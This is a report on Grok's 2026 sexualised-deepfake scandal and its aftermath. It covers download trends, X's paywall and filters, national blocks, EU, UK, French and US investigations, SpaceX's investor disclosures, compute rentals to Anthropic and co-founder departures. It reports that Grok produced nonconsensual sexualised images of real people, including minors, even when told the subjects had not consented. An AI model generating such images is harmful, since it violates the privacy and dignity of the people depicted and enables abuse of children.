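Unlike X, the app let users make images in private and turn pictures into short videos. A WIRED investigation cited by the City of Baltimore found material from the app and website that was "vastly more explicit" than what appeared on X. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, traced sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 to the app. Some people clearly used the app for abuse, but these findings don't show what share of new users did.

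On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, which gave others a further reason to install the Grok app, where they could still create images. Grok was already near the top of the charts, so the limit can't have started the climb, but it may have kept the app there. Grok was still fifth in Apple's store in mid-January, Sherwood News noted, even though sexualised images on X had fallen sharply by then. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X on 13 and 14 January, down from about half two weeks earlier.

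Image editing and the attention it drew are the most likely cause of most of January's rise in downloads above the earlier trend. No other known change to Grok came at the right time, and seasonal growth was too small to explain it. Download estimates cannot show how many people installed the app to sexualise someone's photo. That would take records of what new users did after they opened the app.

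## Limits on Grok's images, national blocks and investigations

X began to limit Grok's image tools on 8 January 2026, when the Grok app was already near the top of the store charts. Three South-East Asian governments blocked Grok soon afterwards, and regulators in Europe and the United States opened cases, most of which were still undecided in December. Nearly all of these measures dealt with Grok inside X rather than the separate app, whose downloads later fell.

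### What X restricted

The worldwide change of 8 January stopped Grok's account on X from making or editing images for people who didn't pay for X. Paying users kept the same access. Free users could no longer request an edit in a reply, but reporters soon found that free users could still edit pictures elsewhere in X, on Grok's website and in the Grok app.

On 14 January X announced a rule that also covered paying users. Its safety team said it had taken "technological measures to prevent the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to a statement quoted in Briefly's *Ireland's data regulator opens investigation into X's Grok*. X also promised to block its users from generating new images of real people in underwear or similar clothes with Grok in places where such images are illegal. Paying users elsewhere could still request them.

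The editing rule referred to the Grok account, which exists only on X, so its wording did not cover the Grok app or website. Someone who wanted to alter a photo in private could use those instead.

AI Forensics measured a sharp drop in sexualised images on X. Most of the drop came before X announced the rule, so the paywall or unannounced filters probably caused most of it.

After the restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On 12 June, the day SpaceX's shares began trading, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence that the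 restrictions failed, because old pictures can stay online after a company blocks new ones. In October, the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, disclosed further restrictions on Grok, nine months after the first.

### The argument over the paywall

Critics said the paywall turned abuse into a source of income. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had merely made the creation of unlawful images a premium service. A European Commission spokesman said it made no difference to the Commission whether people paid to make such images.

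X replied that charging added a layer of protection by helping the company hold people accountable if they used Grok to break the law. Musk accused the critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

X's argument has some merit, since a payment card makes a user easier to trace and the share of sexualised images did drop within days. But many people had asked for these images in public, from their own accounts, and the risk of being identified had not stopped them. From 8 to 14 January, users could pay for a subscription to have Grok post such edits on X, which free users could no longer do. The critics' description was accurate for those six days, but it doesn't establish X's motive. A paywall is quick to switch on, and X may have used it to reduce the number of requests while it built a filter.

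### Countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines blocked it in mid-January. X stayed available in all three countries.

Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. The ministry described sexual deepfakes made without consent as a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia's communications regulator cited obscene and grossly offensive images, which the country's communications law bans people from spreading online. It had already sent notices to X and xAI that month, and found the companies' answers inadequate because they relied mainly on user reports of abuse.

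All three countries restored access after X or xAI added safeguards or made commitments. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools of concern. Malaysia followed on 23 January, after X had added safeguards, and said it would keep watching. Indonesia conditionally restored access on 1 February, after X sent written commitments, and kept the option of blocking Grok again. The longest block lasted about three weeks.

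### The Digital Services Act case

On 8 January the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order preserves evidence and does not accuse the company of anything. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

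To find a breach, the Commission has to establish that X failed to properly assess the risks of adding Grok's features to its service, or failed to take reasonable and effective steps against them. It does not have to prove that X broke the law with each image. X also had to assess, before launch, any feature that would greatly change its risks. The risks covered by the law include the spread of illegal content, such as sexual images of children.

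X's own risk reports may be the strongest evidence against it. X has published three annual reports, and none mentions Grok as a possible risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". On protecting minors, the reports mostly covered age checks and controls on children's access to X, which do little for a child whose photo an adult has altered.

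The omission would matter less if Grok were a separate service that X had no duty to assess. Vergnolle examined this possible defence and concludes that Grok is either part of X or one of its "related systems", both of which the law covers. Vergnolle also found that Grok comes in three variants, so the answer could differ between them. The conclusion is persuasive for the Grok account and the editing button, which worked directly on X users' photos, but less clearly right for the Grok app, which people can use without X.

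Vergnolle also argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law over child abuse images, where the illegality is clearest, it will struggle with more disputed harms. However, the argument relies on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 23,000 images, which used a broad definition, and some of those images may not legally count as child abuse material. The Commission's case is easier to make, because poor risk assessment can break the law whatever the exact number of illegal images.

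The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when the Commission took a step in a similar case that shows what would come next for X. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings that Meta had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can now read the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it may fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

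The Commission took about 32 months to reach provisional findings in the Meta case. The Grok investigation was only ten months old in December, so the lack of a decision does not mean the Commission has dropped it.

The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, after a two-year investigation, for breaches unrelated to Grok's images, including misleading users with its blue checkmarks. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches. X still wants the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission said it would defend the fine. A ruling could affect how boldly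 the Commission acts over Grok, and Vergnolle describes intense American pressure to enforce the law less.

The EU has banned AI "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photo look naked. The ban took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new law more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

### Ireland, France and the UK

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads privacy oversight of X for the whole EU because X's European company is based there. In February, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the use of Grok on X to create and publish sexualised images of people in Europe, including children. Its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said it had been questioning X since the first press reports.

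A photo of an identifiable person, altered or not, is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Four of the law's articles are at issue, according to GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm*. Article 5 sets general principles such as fairness, and Article 6 requires a lawful basis for using someone's data. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product from the start. Article 35 requires them to assess the effects on people before using data in ways likely to put those people at high risk.

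The inquiry therefore covers decisions that X made before anyone typed a request, so X can't answer it simply by blaming users who abused the tool. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, as European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* notes.

French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a criminal investigation. In March 2026, Le Monde reported that they suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. Proof of this would suggest that Musk had sought January's surge in use. The suspicion has not been tested at trial, and Musk's public jokes about the images could equally reflect carelessness.

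Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January under the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). When asked for a response, X pointed to the warning it had given users in early January.

As part of the case, Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and X changed its systems. On 14 October Ofcom said it would keep monitoring the age checks but concentrate on how X handles illegal content and complaints, The News International reported. By then it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties.

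On the same day, Ofcom (2026) published news of X's first quarterly report on hate and terrorist content. X had met agreed targets for reviewing users' reports more quickly, but Ofcom still had serious concerns. Those targets are part of a separate agreement, so meeting them doesn't settle the Grok case. The UK's privacy regulator has its own investigation.

### Cases in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and two days later demanded in a letter that the company stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual images. It is unclear how far the state has taken the matter since.

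People who appear in the images have also sued. In its amended prospectus of 1 June, SpaceX disclosed "putative class action lawsuits" over the images. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and "putative" means that no judge has yet allowed them to represent the whole group. Whether a judge allows this could greatly change the size of the claim, because Grok made so many images. The plaintiffs may find it hard to get permission, because judges want members of a group to have similar claims, and the images differ in how explicit they are, who asked for them and where they appeared.

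The plaintiffs object to how xAI designed Grok. One complaint that Vergnolle cites alleges that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and a lawsuit reported in September accuses the company of training Grok on child abuse material. Neither claim has been proven. The training claim is more serious because it concerns the company's own alleged use of illegal images rather than its users' requests.

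The City of Baltimore has sued X, xAI and SpaceX, and Virginia and Oregon filed their own suits in November 2026. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, asked several companies how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. SpaceX lists that inquiry among its risks.

| Case | Opened | Maximum fine | Latest known position |
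|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | 26 January | 6% of worldwide turnover | Undecided on 3 December (Vergnolle) |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | February | 4% of worldwide turnover | Among the risks SpaceX disclosed in June (SpaceX) |
| Ofcom | January | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Deciding since October whether X met its duties (The News International) |
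| French criminal investigation | | | Suspicion about Musk's motive reported in March (Vergnolle) |
| California attorney general | 14 January | | Demand letter sent in January; later steps unclear |
| US class actions | 2026 | | Under way in June, with no group approved (SpaceX) |
| Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon | 2026 | | The two states sued in November |

No fine or settlement over the images was known as of early December 2026. The size of any European fine will depend heavily on whose revenue regulators count. If they counted all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion under the Digital Services Act, $750 million under the GDPR and $1.9 billion in the UK. If they counted only X's revenue, the maximums would be far lower. The merger may therefore have exposed SpaceX to much larger fines for events before it owned X.

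### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX named Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as legal risks in its prospectus. It wrote that they carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and could make it harder to distribute or earn money from Grok in some places. It also defended them as a way to give users more flexibility and control, and was still describing Spicy mode to investors as part of Grok five months after the scandal.

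The company warned that investigations could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The Jerusalem Post noted that it was unclear whether a regulator could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. The company didn't name a country, and its warning covers X as well as Grok, so it could be referring to the South-East Asian blocks, Brazil's 2024 ban on X, or both. Brazil is an awkward precedent for SpaceX because the country's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over X's conduct before SpaceX owned X.

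Apple and Google could reduce Grok's downloads more than most governments could. SpaceX acknowledged that the two companies could suspend or remove its apps for breaking their content rules. Both kept the Grok app in their stores during the scandal.

SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court by the time it published the prospectus, partly because of complaints about sexualised images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). Its first quarterly report as a listed company, filed on 4 August, put the amount at $354 million (MLex, 2026, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*).

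Neither sum is an estimate of what Grok's images will cost, because the company's cases also involve privacy, patents and content moderation, according to Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*. X's €120 million fine, about $137 million, would account for 39% of the August figure if SpaceX had set aside the full amount. The reserve may have shrunk because SpaceX paid some claims, settled them or came to expect smaller losses.

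The total also leaves out some of the largest risks. Under US accounting rules, a company sets money aside only when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. An investigation that has not reached provisional findings may meet neither condition, so SpaceX could have reserved nothing for the EU's Grok case and still face a large fine.

### Whether restrictions caused the fall in downloads

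The national blocks cannot explain much of the fall in downloads between January and April. All three had ended by early February, two months before April's low figure. They were in force for part of January, so any installs they prevented would have lowered that month's peak and made the later fall look smaller. Blocking Grok's service also doesn't necessarily remove the app from Apple's and Google's stores.

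The blocks might have had a lasting effect if people in those countries lost interest and never returned. AppMagic's published totals are worldwide and don't show how many installs came from Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. The three countries have about 5% of the world's population. Even if they had supplied twice that share of January's downloads, or 2 million, and all of those had disappeared by April, the loss would make up only 17% of the 11.7 million fall. To account for all of it, the three countries would have needed 58% of Grok's January downloads.

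No block applied in the United States, yet Grok's downloads there fell in both February and March.

X's paywall is also a poor explanation for the fall in downloads. It gave free users a reason to install the Grok app, which was still near the top of Apple's US chart a week later. More than half of the 19 days for which Sensor Tower estimated high downloads came after X introduced the paywall.

The 14 January rule fits the timing better. Downloads were high in the first 19 days of January and had fallen by February, so the decline could have begun soon after the rule. X had not restricted the app itself, but the rule removed the app's best publicity, the edited pictures in threads that showed X's users what Grok could do. When those pictures became rare, fewer people had a reason to look for the app. News coverage of the images would have faded as well.

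Interest might have faded about as quickly without any restrictions. People who wanted to try the feature had already done so, and jokes that spread across a social network for two weeks rarely stay popular for months. The published download figures are not detailed enough to separate the effect of the restrictions from this natural loss of interest.

Grok's daily users in the US still rose in February, weeks after X had introduced both limits, and fell only in March. This suggests that the restrictions drove away few people who already had the app. If losing image editing had made many of them give up on Grok, the decline should have started sooner. The restrictions could still have put off new users.

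The restrictions are weakest as an explanation for why downloads kept falling below their earlier level. By the available estimates, Grok had fewer downloads in April than in November, before X added its image-editing button. Removing a feature that arrived in late December can end the surge it caused, but it shouldn't push downloads below November's level. The scandal may have done so by damaging Grok's reputation among people who had never wanted to edit anyone's photo. SpaceX warned investors about this kind of harm, but the download figures can't measure it.

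SpaceX told investors that "periods of decreased Grok app downloads" were due to rivals' new models, the timing of its own updates and wider changes in user behaviour. It did not mention the limits on images in that passage. SpaceX was about to sell shares and had good reason to prefer causes that affect the whole industry, but its explanation fits the spring figures better than the restrictions do. Grok's US downloads fell in March while its main rivals' grew, and they did not rise again until August, when a new Grok model came out.

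## What Grok earns and what renting out its computers earns

SpaceX's AI segment sells access to Grok and advertising on X, and since May 2026 it has also rented its data centres to other AI companies. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was paying about $5 billion a quarter for computing, two-thirds of the segment's revenue. SpaceX doesn't publish Grok's revenue, but its other figures put an upper limit on it.

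### Paying customers

In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% of US AI users surveyed by Recon Analytics paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier, IBTimes UK reports. More than 6% paid for ChatGPT.

About 450 of the survey's 260,000 respondents, or 0.174%, pay. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who pay and n is the number of people surveyed. Here the margin is about 0.016 percentage points, so the true share probably lay between 0.158% and 0.190%. The increase over the year, 0.001 points, corresponds to about three people, so the survey shows no change.

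The margin would be wider if Recon spread its 260,000 interviews over more than one quarter, which is quite possible because the Journal published the result on 11 May, less than halfway through the second quarter. If Recon had divided the interviews evenly over the five quarters from spring 2025 to spring 2026, each quarter would have included 52,000 people, of whom only about 90 paid for Grok. The margin would then be about 0.036 points for one quarter and about 0.05 points for the difference between two quarters. Grok could then have gained or lost 25% of its paying customers without the survey detecting it.

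About 34 times as many respondents paid for ChatGPT as for Grok, a gap far too large to be chance. The Next Web's *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story* (2026) puts Grok's "paid conversion" at a fifth of ChatGPT's, but the survey figures it cites don't support that. Part of the 34-fold gap reflects ChatGPT's larger audience, about nine times Grok's worldwide. If the audience ratio were the same in the US, a Grok user would be about a quarter as likely to pay as a ChatGPT user.

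The survey may also miss people who get Grok's features through X Premium, since they could reasonably answer that they pay for X.

SuperGrok has 1.9 million subscribers, according to a figure attributed to SpaceX's prospectus. Even if all of the roughly 270 million adults in the US used AI, the survey's 0.174% would be only about 470,000 people. Either at least three-quarters of SuperGrok's subscribers are outside the US, or the prospectus figure or the survey figure is wrong.

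### Companies and government agencies

Grok did a little better among companies. In March 2026, 7% of the roughly 500 people surveyed by Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) said their company was using Grok and planned to continue, up from 4% a year earlier. Over the same year, the figure for Claude rose from 21% to 48% and the figure for Gemini from 27% to 40%. ETR described Grok as "barely growing" in large organisations.

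In a sample of 500, 7% is 35 people. If ETR surveyed as many people the year before, the margin of error on the increase is almost three points, about the size of the increase. Grok's use by companies probably grew, but it could have grown by very little or by twice as much as the survey suggests. Claude's 27-point gain is well outside any such margin. The survey doesn't measure how much companies spend, so a firm with a few Grok accounts counts the same as one that uses it everywhere.

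The US government was another weak market. In September 2025 xAI made a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Any agency could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. At that price, the purpose was clearly to win users who might pay more later. By May 2026, according to a Reuters report that The Next Web summarises, the deal had not produced the kind of adoption that OpenAI and Anthropic were achieving.

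The price can't have been the obstacle at 42 cents. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had twice petitioned the White House budget office to suspend federal use of Grok, citing answers it considered racist, antisemitic or false. The Defense Department was less cautious and gave Grok access to classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged that decision because the GSA and the National Security Agency had raised concerns about Grok.

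### The AI segment before the rentals

In 2025 the AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Its revenue grew about 22%, more slowly than its main rivals' revenue.

Much of that revenue came from advertising on X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, based on research by the data firm PitchBook, calculates that without X's advertising the segment supplied 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue. That is roughly $1.2 billion for the year, including subscriptions to X, so Grok earned less.

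January's rush of new users did not visibly raise revenue. On its second-quarter investor call, SpaceX (2026) said the segment's revenue had grown 213% from the first quarter, to $2.6 billion. That implies first-quarter revenue of about $820 million, almost the same as the $813 million in the third quarter of 2025. Growth in Grok subscriptions may have offset weaker advertising, but the record month for downloads did not lift the segment's total. Fortune (2026) reported a first-quarter operating loss of $2.47 billion.

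### Renting computers to Anthropic and Google

The first agreement with Anthropic, announced on 6 May, covered all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and uses over 300 megawatts. Musk had previously called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil".

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that by 12 June the arrangement had grown to cover about 325,000 processors at Colossus 1 and its newer neighbour, Colossus II. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $3,850 per processor, with a reduced fee in May and June while the computers came into service. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

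Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had asked for the short term. US rules require a company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends, and the US securities regulator had asked SpaceX whether it should publish these. In a letter on 1 June, SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, because either side could leave by giving notice and the computers "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

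Dependence on Anthropic then increased sharply. Anthropic, which was preparing its own share sale, published new terms in its prospectus on 26 October.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Maximum total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End of the contract | May 2029 | During 2029 |
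| Earliest notice to leave | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic has committed to paying far less than $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. At $3.1 billion a month from December, the payments it could not avoid from that month on would total roughly $12 billion to $19 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the two agreements.

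SpaceX's accounts refer only to a "Customer B", which supplied 34.5% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The size of the payments is consistent with this, since they averaged about $1.7 billion a month, between the June rate and the one due in December. Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer.

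Google also rents computing from SpaceX for about $920 million a month. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), a Reuters report, names the AI developer Reflection AI as a third customer. In July SpaceX signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, with payments starting in October.

How profitable the rentals are depends on which costs one counts. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, plausibly estimated that the company would recover new investments in just under a year. Morningstar concluded that Anthropic's payments would recover SpaceX's investment in under a month, which seems far too fast. It relied on an early draft of the prospectus, which put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. SpaceX spent about $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter while its capacity grew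 by 400 megawatts, or nearly $40 million per megawatt. Some of that money paid for capacity still under construction, but the difference is so large that the $2.7 million probably leaves out the processors.

### Retreat or spare capacity

Some analysts took the rentals as a sign that Musk was giving up on building a leading AI model. Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, said SpaceX had computers to spare because Grok had not impressed in a competitive market, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). He welcomed the short-term income but thought renting was a weaker business in the long term. According to Morningstar's analysis, SpaceX would be unlikely to rent the servers that train Grok to a direct competitor if Grok were what set the company apart.

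Falling demand for Grok can only partly explain how SpaceX could give up Colossus 1. When fewer people use a chatbot, the company needs fewer computers to answer them, but training a model takes the same amount of computing however many people use it afterwards. The Next Web describes Colossus 1 as the main place where xAI trained Grok, so SpaceX could give it up only if it trained less or had somewhere else to train.

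SpaceX did have computing capacity elsewhere. Its total grew from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later, and Colossus 1 makes up only about a fifth of the later figure. Computing was also scarce enough in 2026 that even a company with a very successful model might have rented some out. A data centre that earns back its cost within a year is a good investment regardless of how Grok is doing.

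Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told investors in August that the company was expanding capacity "to meet our own needs as Grok expands", along with those of customers such as Google and Anthropic. That plan doesn't guarantee Grok any minimum capacity.

Musk was more specific on the same call, saying he expected to use "maybe 10%" of the company's computing to train Grok. That would be 140 megawatts of the 1.4 gigawatts available in June, less than half of what Anthropic received at Colossus 1 alone. But Musk also predicted that capacity would be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 by the end of 2027, and ten per cent of that would be at least 750 megawatts. If SpaceX builds as fast as he expects, the computing used to train Grok could grow several times over even as Grok's share of the total shrinks.

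In October Musk said SpaceX aimed to split its computing equally between its own products and outside customers. An equal split can be consistent with using 10% for training, because SpaceX's half also has to run Grok for users and power its coding tools.

SpaceX also kept releasing models. Grok 4.5 came out in July and Grok 4.6 in August, and Musk promised Grok 5 by the end of the year. These releases suggest that SpaceX hadn't completely given up on developing models, but they don't show that it was catching up with the leaders.

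The "spare capacity" explanation fits the first agreement better than the later ones. In May SpaceX rented out an existing data centre after building a newer one next door. By October it had more than doubled Anthropic's monthly bill and given up the right to reclaim the computers before the spring. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports from the company's filing that SpaceX was also preparing more capacity for outside customers, so it was building for the rental business regardless of what Grok needed.

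### How much of the new revenue came from Grok

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. By then SpaceX had renamed the segment "Super Intelligence". It also made its first operating profit, $431 million.

| Quarter | AI segment revenue | Operating result | Payments from Anthropic |
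|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $0.81 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | None |
| First quarter 2026 | About $0.82 billion | Loss of $2.47 billion | None |
| Second quarter 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $7.56 billion | Profit of $0.43 billion | About $5.0 billion |

The payments in the last column are SpaceX's total revenue multiplied by Cape Fear Advisors' figure for Customer B's share of it. They rose by about $3.5 billion between the second and third quarters, accounting for 70% of the segment's growth.

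Advertising brought in $538 million in the third quarter. Subtracting that and Anthropic's payments from the segment's revenue of $7.56 billion leaves about $2 billion, or about a quarter of the total. The remainder includes revenue from Google, Reflection AI and any other tenants, Cursor, subscriptions to X, and Grok. Grok's revenue was therefore less than $2 billion, and probably far less. One full month of payments from Google would account for almost half of the remainder.

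Subscriptions give a rough lower figure for what Grok earns. If SuperGrok had 1.9 million subscribers who each paid $30 a month, they would bring in $171 million a quarter, about 2% of the segment's revenue. Discounts would reduce that amount, while business customers, more expensive plans and people who buy X Premium partly for Grok would add to it.

Grok's income was nevertheless probably growing. New computing agreements contributed $1.6 billion in the second quarter, leaving about $960 million from everything else, about $140 million more than in the first quarter. SpaceX attributed part of the increase to subscriptions to Grok and X, and advertising grew by only 7%. Subscription spending therefore rose while downloads of the Grok app fell. SpaceX reports Grok and X together, so X may have supplied most of the growth.

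Without Anthropic's payments, the AI segment would still be losing heavily. If Anthropic had paid nothing in the third quarter and costs had stayed the same, the segment's $431 million profit would have been a loss of about $4.6 billion. In practice, SpaceX would have saved some electricity and looked for another tenant.

The profit also leaves out most of what SpaceX is spending on new data centres, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. SpaceX invested $16.4 billion in AI in the third quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue.

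### The Cursor purchase

Cursor gave SpaceX a product that companies already paid for, in the part of the market where Grok was weakest. The $60 billion price was almost 19 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. SpaceX planned to combine the two companies' engineering and sales teams, which could help it sell Grok to Cursor's customers.

SpaceX said Cursor, the computing agreements and greater adoption of Grok contributed to the segment's growth in the third quarter, but it did not say how much Cursor added. The purchase closed in August, so the accounts include Cursor for only part of that quarter. Including it for the full fourth quarter should be enough to make that quarter look better.

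Cursor's sales don't show how much Grok earns, because Cursor's customers can also use models from other companies. Someone may pay SpaceX for Cursor and do all their coding with Claude. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is also weaker evidence of commitment to Grok than its price suggests, because SpaceX could earn money from Cursor even if Grok never became the best model for writing code.

### Signs of recovery since the summer

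Guillermo Rauch, head of the software hosting company Vercel, argued in the spring that Grok could still win over developers because they switch models quickly. SpaceX's later figures give this some support. Shotwell said in August that use of Grok's models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), had tripled after the release of Grok 4.5. But no starting level has been published, and a few customers with large automated jobs can use as many tokens as a great many people chatting.

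A clearer sign came from Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI launched in August. It is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps, such as browsing websites or processing invoices. By early October it had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shotwell said businesses were the fastest-growing group of users and used it for computer support, sales, marketing and engineering.

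It is unclear how many of the 800,000 were new customers. If SuperGrok subscribers could use Grok Bot under their existing plan, they would count as paid users without adding revenue. Rapid growth is also easier for a two-month-old product.

On 1 November, Musk told a customer who had complained of using up an allowance four days early that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". An agent needs much more computing than a chatbot because it works through many steps for each request, and customers on a fixed plan don't necessarily pay more when they use it more.

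SpaceX can't rent out the processors that Grok Bot uses, and Musk said Grok Bot might eventually use most of the company's AI computing. If Anthropic pays $3,850 a month for a processor, Grok Bot has to earn more than that from the same processor, after its other costs, to be the better use of it.

Paid use of Grok by businesses has therefore probably grown since the spring, though the evidence comes from SpaceX itself. Consumer use shows less sign of a recovery. Recon's and ETR's published results predate Grok 4.5 and Grok Bot, and US downloads of the Grok app rose only modestly in August.

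A change in how SpaceX sells Grok will make any recovery harder to measure. On 12 October the company announced a single plan that covers Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium (SpaceXSI, *Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026). The $30 version includes the benefits of three subscriptions that together used to cost $90 a month. Existing customers can keep their old plans. Someone who joins for Cursor or for fewer advertisements on X will now also be a paying Grok customer, even if they never use Grok.

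## Who left SpaceXAI, when, and where they went

All 11 people who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026, before SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July. By mid-May, more than 50 other researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had also left. In November the company laid off about 60 more people, most of the team behind its image and video tool.

### The co-founders

Four of the 11 left before SpaceX bought xAI. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, moved to OpenAI in mid-2024. Christian Szegedy, a former Google engineer, left in February 2025, and Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left that August to start a venture capital firm. Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons, according to Nolan.

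The other seven left within eight weeks of the merger. Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, announced his exit on 9 February, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced his the next day. Ba had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. His farewell post thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) links his exit to tension over demands for better models. Six of Musk's 11 co-founders had now left.

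Toby Pohlen left only a few weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, xAI's project to build an AI agent that could do anything an office worker does. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) called Macrohard the company's biggest AI bet. xAI reportedly paused the project in March.

Guodong Zhang's exit is the most closely connected to January's surge in downloads, because he oversaw Grok's image generation. He announced it on 12 March, about two months after X restricted image editing. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) also names Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, in its account of that week's exits. In his farewell, quoted in Futurism's *Starting Over*, Zhang called his three years at xAI a "wild journey" and gave no reason for leaving. Zihang Dai left at about the same time,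 according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*.

Of the remaining two, Manuel Kroiss, who led pre-training, told people in March that he was leaving. Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider described as Musk's "right-hand operator", left on 27 March.

| Co-founder | Role at xAI | Left | Publicly known reason or next job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI | Nolan |
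| Christian Szegedy | | February 2025 | | Nolan |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm | Nolan |
| Greg Yang | | January 2026 | Health | Nolan |
| Tony Wu | Reasoning | 9 February | | Nolan |
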